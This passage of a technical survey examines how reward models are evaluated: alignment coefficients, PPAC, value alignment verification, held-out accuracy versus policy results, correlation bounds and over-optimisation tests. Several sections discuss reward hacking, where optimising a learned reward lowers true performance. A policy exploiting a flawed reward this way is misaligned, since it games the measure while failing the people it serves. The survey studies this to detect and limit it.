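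*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) followed up with a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six participants who had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time for the five who had not. These groups are small. The standard error in the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which is what would result if one participant's reward always worked and the other four never did. In that case, one more reward that always worked would have doubled the group's average.

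The number of comparisons the coefficient needs seems to depend on the task. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories put 54 reward functions in a similar order to scores from 1,200 trajectories (a Kendall correlation of 0.83, rising to 0.93 with 25 trajectories). A complete ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairwise comparisons. In a racing game, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict a vision-language model's preferences between trained agents with accuracy well above chance.

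### PPAC

Wang and colleagues argue that pairs of good and bad trajectories can't distinguish an excellent reward model from a fairly good one. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) uses the same pairs to build a series of policies between bad and good, then checks whether the reward model ranks those policies correctly. It assumes that one expert policy, optimal under the true reward, produced all the preferred trajectories, and that one worse policy produced all the rejected ones. The procedure has five steps.

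1. Estimate the expert's action values from the preferred trajectories. The action value $Q^E(s,a)$ is the expected true return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert. PPAC estimates it with SPOIL, an imitation algorithm that Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) introduced in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*. SPOIL alternates between finding values that favour the expert's actions over the current policy's and moving the policy towards actions with high values.
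2. Train a policy $\pi_1$ to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve it repeatedly by making actions with high expert values more likely:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^E(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

4. Keep $K$ policies from this chain, spaced about evenly by estimated value.
5. Run each policy from the starting states in the data, add up the rewards that the reward model gives, and rank the policies by the totals. PPAC is the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order of the chain, averaged over starting states.

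As an example of the third step, if a state has two actions with expert values 1 and 0, and $\alpha = 1$, a policy that picks the better action 20% of the time will pick it 40% of the time after one update, 65% after two and 83% after three.

The tester builds the chain once and can then score any number of reward models without training a policy on them. But someone must be able to run the policies, so recorded trajectories aren't enough.

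Wang's team tested PPAC on DoorKey and HalfCheetah, using five rewards that they had built to run from best to worst.

| Reward | Pairwise coefficient, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
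| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.0 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC ranked the rewards in the intended order and treated the shaped reward as equal to the true one, which sampled STARC had failed to do in the same test. The DoorKey chain had five policies. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.9, so a score of 0.98 corresponds to about one such swap for every five starting states.

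The pairwise coefficient did badly largely because of the data. For each DoorKey task, it used five trajectories from a fully trained policy and five from a half-trained one, and any reward that prefers the fully trained policy gets a perfect score. Muslimani's team had recommended a much more varied set. The coefficient does separate learned rewards when it uses trajectories from a whole training run. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), the rewards from five learning methods scored between 0.26 and 0.72 on a walking task. A fairer comparison would have given the pairwise coefficient trajectories from every policy in PPAC's chain.

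The bottom row is odd because a reward that carries no information should score around 0. In DoorKey, the likely reason is that the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. Better policies finish sooner, so a constant positive reward per step gives them a lower total and reverses the ranking. A constant of −1 per step would presumably have scored close to +1. This doesn't explain the HalfCheetah result, since episodes there normally have a fixed length. The single random reward tested may have happened to favour slow running.

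### What PPAC takes for granted

In these experiments, the preferred trajectories came from a well-trained policy. Human comparisons are rarely this consistent, and the same trajectory can be preferred in one comparison and rejected in the next. If the preferred behaviour is only decent, the policies in the chain improve only to that level. If the supposed expert has a bad habit, such as braking too late, the policies near the top of the chain will have it too, so a reward model that rightly penalises late braking may score lower than one that does not penalise it.

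The action values are on weaker ground than the expert assumption. Wang and colleagues write that SPOIL converges to the expert's true action values, but the theorem by Moulin and colleagues promises only that the policy SPOIL returns will earn nearly as much as the expert. SPOIL chooses its values to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, a_{\text{expert}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{policy}})\big],$$

averaged over the states the expert visits. Once the policy matches the expert, this difference is zero for every possible $Q$, so nothing in the objective selects the true one. Wang's team does acknowledge that too little data can make the estimates unreliable and break the order of the chain.

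Even perfect action values don't guarantee that order. They measure how good an action is if the expert takes over afterwards, but the policies in the chain have to continue without the expert. For example, a policy might choose between a safe path worth 5 and a narrow bridge worth 10 if it gets across and 0 if it falls. The starting policy chooses the bridge half the time and gets across on 1% of its attempts, so it earns 2.55 on average. One exact update with $\alpha = 5$ raises its chance of choosing the bridge to 73%, but its chance of crossing only to 7%, so its average falls to 1.85. A second update raises the average to 3.73. This contradicts the paper's claim that every exact update improves the policy from every state, and it means that PPAC would give the true reward a lower score for ranking these policies correctly. The true reward's scores of 0.98 and 0.99 suggest that such dips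 were rare in DoorKey and HalfCheetah, but a tester couldn't compute those scores on a task where the true reward is unknown.

The experiment also uses only five hand-built rewards, which cover few of the ways a reward model can be wrong. The two partly wrong ones each differ from the true reward by a single bonus, while a learned network can have many errors at once. The researchers ranked the rewards by how they built them, not by the true returns of policies trained on them, so the experiment doesn't show how much regret to expect from a reward model that scores 0.64, or whether using it would do any harm.

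Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score certifies a reward model only within the coverage of the trajectories provided. The Mirage reward, which has a false peak on the far side of a wall, would probably get a nearly perfect score, because the trajectories in a chain from a half-trained policy to an expert are unlikely to go there. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about behavioural tests in general.

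### Verifying values with a few questions

A tester who can choose the comparisons may need very few of them. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to design a short set of questions that any aligned agent will pass and any other agent will fail. They call an agent aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward.

Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally for the human. Wherever $a$ is an optimal action and $b$ is not, the agent's own weights $w'$ should satisfy

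$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0.$$

If $w'$ satisfies all of these inequalities, every policy that is optimal for the agent's reward is also optimal for the human's. Most of the inequalities follow from a few others, and linear programming can remove the redundant ones. An agent's preference between two trajectories gives an inequality of the same form, so a handful of well-chosen comparisons can replace the full list. On a small island grid with a goal, plain ground and water, two comparisons were enough. One checked that the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other that it would rather walk on ground than in water.

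This guarantee requires the human and the agent to use the same features. If the agent on the island also cared about flowers, which neither comparison involved, it could give them any weight and still pass. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can come from a neural network, so the weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks. A tester would still need to know that the true reward is a weighted sum of those same network features.

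The exact test also requires the human's weights to work out which comparisons are sufficient. When people can only state preferences, the researchers collect answers to a set of questions, then keep the questions that are informative and not redundant. In a driving simulator with artificial humans, one six-question test built this way classified every candidate reward correctly. In a pilot with the researchers' own preferences, the best accuracy was 72%, on rewards chosen so that about half were aligned. The researchers had labelled a reward as aligned if one optimal trajectory looked reasonable, and they concede that this could miss misbehaviour in states that are hard to reach.

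Finally, the proof covers only rational agents, which always choose the best action under their own reward. A policy trained on a reward model may not do that, so it may fail even if the reward model passes. Testing the policy directly can't give certainty either, because Brown's team proved that no finite number of observed actions can verify a policy that may act at random. For example, a policy that makes a fatal choice 1% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of avoiding that choice 100 times in a row.

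## Held-out accuracy, correlation and what they predict

People who build reward models for language models can seldom run the checks described so far, because they have neither exact rewards nor expert trajectories. They usually have pairs of answers with the better one labeled. The standard test is therefore held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. RewardBench 2, one of the main benchmarks, takes about eight minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Training a policy to see how useful the reward model is takes far longer, so developers would like the accuracy score to predict the result.

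### How a reward model gets its score

For a prompt $x$, a learned reward $\hat r$ and a true reward $r$, accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc} = P\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big],$$

where the pair $y, y'$ comes from some chosen distribution. The same reward model can have very different accuracies on different distributions.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark called PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) that uses two sets of comparisons. The first is 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The second comes from 2,555 prompts whose answers can be checked. For each prompt, the tester draws five pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, all from a single model. Frick's team dropped most prompts on which fewer than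 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. This removes lucky guesses and prompts that are too easy, but also most cases where bad answers are rare, as in the 1-in-1,000 example.

RewardBench 2 gives the reward model four answers to most prompts, only one of them good, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% expected with two answers. One category instead uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the score gaps between good answers are smaller than the gap between good and bad ones.

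Even good systems have low agreement with human votes. The best reward model in PPE agreed with 66.6% of the votes, and a panel of language-model judges agreed with 68.6%. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the votes, so these figures can't be compared directly with accuracy on checkable answers.

### Does the score predict the policy?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same language model and the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model took a turn as the gold reward model while the other nine played learned ones, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination the researchers measured the learned model's accuracy on the first RewardBench, and then optimised a policy against it. They measured the outcome as a share of the achievable improvement:

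$$\frac{G_R(\pi_{\hat R}) - G_R(\pi_0)}{G_R(\pi_R) - G_R(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\pi_{\hat R}$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies optimised against the learned and gold rewards. A value of 1 means optimising against the learned reward worked as well as optimising against the gold one, and a negative value means it made the policy worse than $\pi_0$.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common policy gradient algorithm). Reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. These conditions probably favour accuracy, because flipping labels at random makes reward models noisier to different degrees but doesn't make one overrate long answers and another overrate confident ones. The 90 combinations also come from only ten reward models, so they are far from independent.

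Malik and colleagues found a larger difference between the two uses when they tested RewardBench 2. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of best-of-16 selection. The PPO results for 17 reward models were very different. The policy, a version of the open Llama-based language model Tulu 3, scored 54.1 on average before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
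|---|---|---|---|
| Three built from Llama Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu, trained on a different set of prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Eight built from Tulu, trained on matching prompts | 55.5–68.5 | 51.2–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| One more like these, with a lower score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Three poor ones built from Tulu | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

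(The two result columns average different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, was the best at selecting among 16 answers, but training on it barely improved the policy, from 54.1 to 54.5. Eight reward models matched the policy in both origin and prompts (the paper calls them on-policy). Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5 but made almost no difference to PPO performance, and the model with the lowest score produced the best result. The correlation within this group is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight models.

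The PPO results may look more alike than they would be in practice, because Malik's team reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model across several training settings. A reward model that improves the policy for a while and then ruins it is therefore scored on the policy at its best. A developer who lacks the ground truth can't choose a checkpoint this way.

Frick's team used each of nine popular reward models to separately train the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and another answer, drawn at random by rank, became the rejected one. The team then trained on these pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones and does not call the reward model during training.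 Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies without knowing which was which.

The policies' scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, a gap that on the site's scale means the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. The untrained model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models had brought no improvement. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, finished last. InternLM2-20B was more accurate on the checkable prompts than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its policy scored well below the smaller model's, at 1173 against 1204.

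Accuracy on human votes predicted these scores better than any other metric the team tried, and the paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77. With nine models, that is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many metrics after seeing the results inflates the figure. The correlations can also depend heavily on one reward model. Average accuracy on the checkable prompts has a correlation of about 0.6 with the final scores, but this falls to about 0.3 when the best reward model is removed.

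Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Frick and colleagues had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the scores covered a narrow range, which makes any correlation unreliable. The result is still a reason not to choose between two leading reward models by their place on a public ranking.

More recent work has not shown that accuracy predicts policy results well. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, wrote pairs of answers of similar general quality in which only one suits the particular user. They used six reward models to select answers from a very small policy and to train it. The rank correlation between accuracy and the results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two older personal benchmarks. With a sample of only six models, a correlation would need to be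 nearly 0.9 to be significant. The paper calls its rankings statistically robust because each accuracy rests on about a thousand pairs, but more pairs don't enlarge the sample of models. Plesner's medical graders, also from 2026, had equal F1 scores but opposite effects on the policy, which is another reason not to rely on one number.

A low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, at least when the test resembles the model's intended use. A high score is fairly good evidence that the model will work for best-of-N sampling when N is at most a few dozen. The score doesn't help much in choosing among decent reward models for reinforcement learning.

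### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write out a comparison before naming the better answer, so a tester can check their reasons as well as their verdicts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone describes a presentation that went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer uses bullet points. A policy trained with this reward model could learn to write bullet points.

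Lai's team compared each judge's reasons with reference reasons and called a correct verdict spurious if the judge had missed the decisive point. Their fidelity score counts only the verdicts that are right for the right reason:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious share}).$$

The judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy on three benchmarks, but on one of them, HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. This difference might matter in training. When the researchers trained the same policy with each judge, the learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

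Across all the judges that the team used for training, accuracy correlated with policy quality at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the fidelity score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The gap is striking, but much of it comes from one judge, RRM-32B. The paper lists average results for the policies trained with the other six judges, and among those six the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity, which checks the judge's reasons, still looks like the better predictor, but its advantage is much smaller, and six judges are too few to establish it.

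The six include a counterexample. Training Qwen3-14B further on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% but lowered its fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%. The policy then trained with it scored slightly better than before, 59.4 against 59.1, which is the direction predicted by the change in accuracy, not the change in fidelity.

The reference reasons are another weak point. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, using human comments for HelpSteer3 and only the labels for the other two benchmarks, and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. A judge that reasons soundly but differently from Gemini loses points. People checked 53 of these decisions and mostly agreed (an F1 score of 0.90), but they compared against the same reference reasons. The reasons a judge writes down may also not be what determined its verdict. Ordinary reward models output only a number, so they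 give no reasons to check.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy and best-of-N both depend only on the order of the scores, whereas policy gradient also uses the sizes of the gaps between them. This helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than policy gradient results.

Suppose a policy gives four equally likely answers whose true rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Reward model A scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, in perfect order. Reward model B scores them −0.9, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.8, so it swaps the middle two and gets five of the six pairs right. In the simplest kind of policy gradient, each answer's log-odds weight changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. At the start of training the true reward then grows at the rate

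$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(\hat r(y) - \bar{\hat r}\big)\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where the bars denote averages. The rate is 48 times as high with B as with A. For best-of-N, A is the better choice, because it never picks the wrong answer.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general result in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own answers to a prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such answers. The time needed to raise the expected reward, learned or true, by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the starting policy's reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If $V$ is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly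 accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it faster. This second proof covers only a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, and both proofs assume exact gradients. They report the same pattern in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, where a learned reward sometimes trained a policy better than the true reward did.

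Rescaling a reward model's scores changes their variance. Multiplying A's scores by 50 would make it about as fast as B, so reward models need a common scale before their variances can be compared. Rescaling doesn't help a reward model that separates answers widely on some prompts and barely on others. High variance alone doesn't show that a reward model is good, since random scores can also have high variance. A reward model for reinforcement learning needs to both order answers well and spread them out.

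The variance of a reward model's scores depends on the policy, so the same reward model can separate one policy's answers clearly and give another's nearly equal scores. That could be part of why Llama-based reward models worked so badly for training Tulu, but Malik and colleagues didn't test it.

An average over all prompts can also hide a reward model's weakness on one kind of prompt. InternLM2-7B averaged 60% on PPE, but it preferred the correct answer in 73% of mathematics pairs and the correct program in only 44% of coding pairs, which is worse than guessing. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's results on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the human votes better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, compared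 with 0.29 for accuracy on chat prompts. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy on mathematics prompts and results on mathematics was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the answers to others.

The evidence for using on-policy test answers is mixed. When Wen's team drew test answers only from the policy's own model, the correlation with PPO results was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for RewardBench's mixed answers, but the correlation with best-of-N results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers mattered more. Best-of-N results were easiest to predict from pairs of a middling and a poor answer, and PPO results from pairs of a very good and a middling one. PPO moves the policy further, so its results depend more on whether the reward model can still tell good answers apart. However, the reward models in these experiments differed only in label noise,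 so none had a particular tendency to overrate its own policy's style.

Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the number of human comparisons stayed fixed, the extra answers had no real advantage for PPO.

Finally, held-out accuracy doesn't account for the size of errors. Ranking a disastrous answer above a good one counts the same as misordering two nearly equal answers. The ordinary correlation between learned and true scores does weigh errors by size and, unlike accuracy, comes with a guarantee about the optimised policy.

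### What a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) begin *Correlated Proxies* by observing that people choose a substitute reward because it tracks the true one on familiar behaviour. They call a learned reward $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the behaviour of a starting policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a reward and getting a lower true reward than the starting policy gets.

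How far the policy can safely move depends on the χ² divergence. Write $w(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which optimisation makes an answer more or less likely. Then

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(w(y) - 1)^2\big],$$

averaged over prompts. In tasks with many steps, $w$ compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action. KL divergence averages the logarithm of $w$, so χ² is much more sensitive to answers that become hundreds of times more common.

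Now measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the starting policy, and call the results $P$ (learned) and $T$ (true). The bound takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned} &P = rT + e, \quad\text{where } \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e] = 0 \text{ and } \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^2] = 1 - r^2; \\ &\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(w-1)\,e] \le \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}; \\ &\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[e]}{r} \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}. \end{aligned}$$

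The first line splits the learned reward into a part proportional to the true reward and an error $e$ uncorrelated with it. The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound how much error the new policy can collect. The third rearranges the first. The developer can measure $\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]$, the gain in learned reward, without ground truth.

For best-of-N, an answer whose rank is a fraction $u$ of the way up the scale becomes $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely, which gives

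$$\chi^2 = \frac{N^2}{2N-1} - 1 = \frac{(N-1)^2}{2N-1}.$$

This grows like $N/2$, while the KL divergence grows only like $\log N$. Suppose that $r = 0.9$ and that the learned scores follow a normal distribution. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the average, and χ² is $225/31 \approx 7.26$. The guaranteed true gain is therefore

$$\frac{1.77 - \sqrt{0.19 \times 7.26}}{0.9} \approx 0.66.$$

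| N | χ² | Gain in learned reward | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| 32 | 15.3 | 2.07 | 0.41 | 1.86 |
| 64 | 31.3 | 2.34 | none | 2.11 |

The guarantee is strongest at about nine or ten samples and disappears at 58. With more samples, the learned reward still rises, but the correlation no longer rules out a policy worse than the starting one.

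In the last column the two rewards are jointly normal, so the true reward follows the learned one in a straight line, with the same scatter everywhere. The true gain is then $r$ times the learned gain, and it keeps growing with the number of samples. At 16 samples it is about 1.6, more than twice what the bound guarantees. Both columns assume the same correlation and the same distribution of learned scores, but they differ in where the errors are. The bound allows the errors to be concentrated among the answers with the highest learned scores, which are the ones that best-of-N selects. The bound has to allow for this, because one can construct a true reward with a correlation of 0.9 for which best-of-58 gains nothing.

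The earlier 1-in-1,000 example comes close to this worst case. If the faulty answers get a learned score of 1, the correlation between learned and true reward is 0.994. The guarantee ends at about 500 samples, and the selected answers become worse than unselected ones at about 700.

The jointly normal case also gives a conversion between accuracy and correlation:

$$\mathrm{acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin r.$$

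A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of 86% on random pairs of the policy's own answers. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, for which the guarantee ends at best-of-13. Wen and colleagues used the same assumption, that the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, to predict how much of a gain in learned reward would be real. Several of their reward models deviated widely from the prediction. At similar accuracies, heavier selection rarely lowered the true reward with one gold model but lowered it for nearly every learned reward with another. The normal column is therefore not a reliable forecast.

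Using the bound requires true scores, not just comparisons. It also requires the true value of $r$, but a tester has only an estimate. In the 1-in-1,000 example, a sample of 500 answers contains no faulty one 61% of the time. The estimated correlation is then exactly 1, and the formula implies that the whole learned gain is real at any N. Pooling answers across prompts can also make the correlation misleading. Prompts that are easy to answer well tend to raise both rewards, so the correlation can be high even if the reward model can't rank the answers to any single prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards before computing the correlation avoids this.

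Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that training should penalise χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. In their experiments, which included traffic control, blood glucose regulation and language models, the χ² penalty often led to a higher true reward and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

### What to report besides accuracy

Someone deciding whether to use a reward model needs more than its accuracy, and most of the extra figures come from data that the tester already has:

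- The number of comparisons behind the accuracy figure, and how often human judges agree with each other on them.
- Accuracy for each category of prompt, with the worst category stated, and for each source of answers, including the policy to be trained.
- Accuracy on pairs of good answers. For reinforcement learning this matters more than the ability to spot bad ones.
- The correlation with the true reward within prompts, on the starting policy's answers, and the N or χ² at which the guarantee runs out. If only comparisons are available, no such figure exists, and the report should state that.
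- The reward variance on the same answers, on a common scale, and the share of prompts on which it is close to zero.
- The language model and prompts from which the reward model was built, next to those of the policy. In RewardBench 2 a mismatch here did more damage to PPO than 13 points of benchmark score.
- For judges that write reasons, the share of correct verdicts with a sound reason, and who or what decided that the reason was sound.

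## Optimising against the reward model while the truth is held back

None of these figures shows directly what optimisation will do. An optimisation test does, in five steps:

1. Freeze the reward model and set aside prompts that neither it nor the policy has seen.
2. Optimise a policy against it in steps, and keep the policy from each step. A step can be a larger N in best-of-N or a later checkpoint in a training run.
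3. At every step, sample answers to the reserved prompts and score them with both the learned reward and the truth.
4. Subtract the starting policy's average from each kind of score and divide by its standard deviation, so that both curves start at zero on a common scale.
5. Plot both curves against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

The learned reward and the true reward usually both rise at first. Over-optimisation begins where the true reward starts to fall, and that point is the limit on how much optimisation of this kind the reward model can withstand. The tester must not use the ground truth in any earlier decision. If they use it to tune the learning rate or discard bad runs, the true reward will look better than a developer without ground truth could expect.

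### The original experiment

People can't label thousands of answers at every step. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a gold reward model take their place. It was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and it labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each one by best-of-N and by PPO. The gold reward rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the curves:

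$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The curves rise more steeply when $\alpha$ is larger and fall earlier when $\beta$ is larger. Setting the slopes to zero gives a best-of-N peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and a reinforcement learning peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with height $\beta d$. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a developer could in principle use tests on small reward models to predict the peak for a large one.

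Gao's team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but it has fitted other data well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward, and found that it had half the error of a quadratic curve.

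Adding a KL penalty to PPO made the policy stop sooner but did not raise the gold reward at any given KL. A tester could therefore train without a penalty and use the gold reward curve to choose the best stopping point, although Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

### What each kind of optimisation can find

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning are the usual choices for step 2. A third option, exponential tilting, starts from a fixed sample of answers and gives each one the weight

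$$w_i = \frac{e^{\lambda \hat r(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda \hat r(y_j)}}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ moves weight towards the answers with the highest learned reward. The weighted sample approximates the policy that KL-penalised reinforcement learning would reach if it optimised perfectly with a penalty strength of $1/\lambda$.

| | Best-of-N | Exponential tilting | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
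| Work for each new reward model | Scoring a fixed pool of answers | The same | A training run |
| What matters in the scores | Only their order | Order and gaps | Order and gaps |
| Furthest reach with 8,192 answers per prompt | 8.0 nats | 9.0 nats | No fixed limit |
| Answers it can find | Those in the pool | Those in the pool | Also ones the starting policy would almost never write |

One pool is enough for the whole best-of-N curve. If a prompt has $S$ answers and $r_{(j)}$ is the true reward of the one ranked $j$th from the bottom by the reward model, the average true reward of best-of-N is

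$$V_N = \sum_{j=N}^{S} \frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{S}{N}}\, r_{(j)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that answer $j$ is the highest-ranked of N answers drawn from the pool. The formula needs the true reward of nearly every answer, which is feasible with a gold model but not with human judges. Judges can instead label only the winners, which takes at most 1,200 labels for six values of N and 200 prompts, and fewer if the same answer wins at several values of N.

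A KL limit that is safe for best-of-N does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Some of that KL can come from wording changes that affect neither the gold reward nor the learned reward. When they plotted gold reward against learned reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

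According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the risk depends on whether a method can both produce the bad behaviour and favour it. On that view, neither policy gradient nor best-of-N is simply the stronger test. Policy gradient barely reinforces the rare overrated answers that best-of-N picks out, but it can move step by step towards answers that would not appear in a pool of 8,192. The best choice is the method the developer plans to use, with best-of-N as a first test that needs little compute.

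### Locating the peak

A single prompt is nearly useless for finding the peak, because the curve becomes smooth only after averaging over many prompts. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The winner's learned score rises throughout as N increases, but its gold score falls and then recovers. At N = 10 the winner is a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000 it is a description of a tornado, at −0.34, and at N = 30,000 it is a pothole, at 0.55.

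Even an averaged curve usually peaks before the end, by chance alone. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, therefore compute a confidence interval for the drop from the peak to the end that accounts for choosing the peak after seeing the data. They tested two reward models on 500 mathematics problems with 256 answers each, and varied how much of the question the reward model could see. Five of the eight curves peaked before N = 256, but only one of the five drops was clearly real. In that case the reward model saw the answer without the question, and the share of correct picks fell by 6.0 percentage points after N = 4 (interval 3.2 to 8.8). With the question included, the same reward model peaked at N = 64 and then lost 0.5 points (interval −1.2 to 2.2).

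The same team examined 13 reward models on the five kinds of checkable prompt in PPE. Only one of the 65 combinations showed a clear rise and fall. Three others got worse from the first extra sample, by up to 17 points at N = 32. All four were on programming problems, and one involved InternLM2-7B, which prefers the wrong program in most pairs. Over-optimisation is therefore far from universal at small N. However, the pools held only 32 answers per prompt, and Gui and colleagues prove that no pool can rule out a decline at N larger than the pool.

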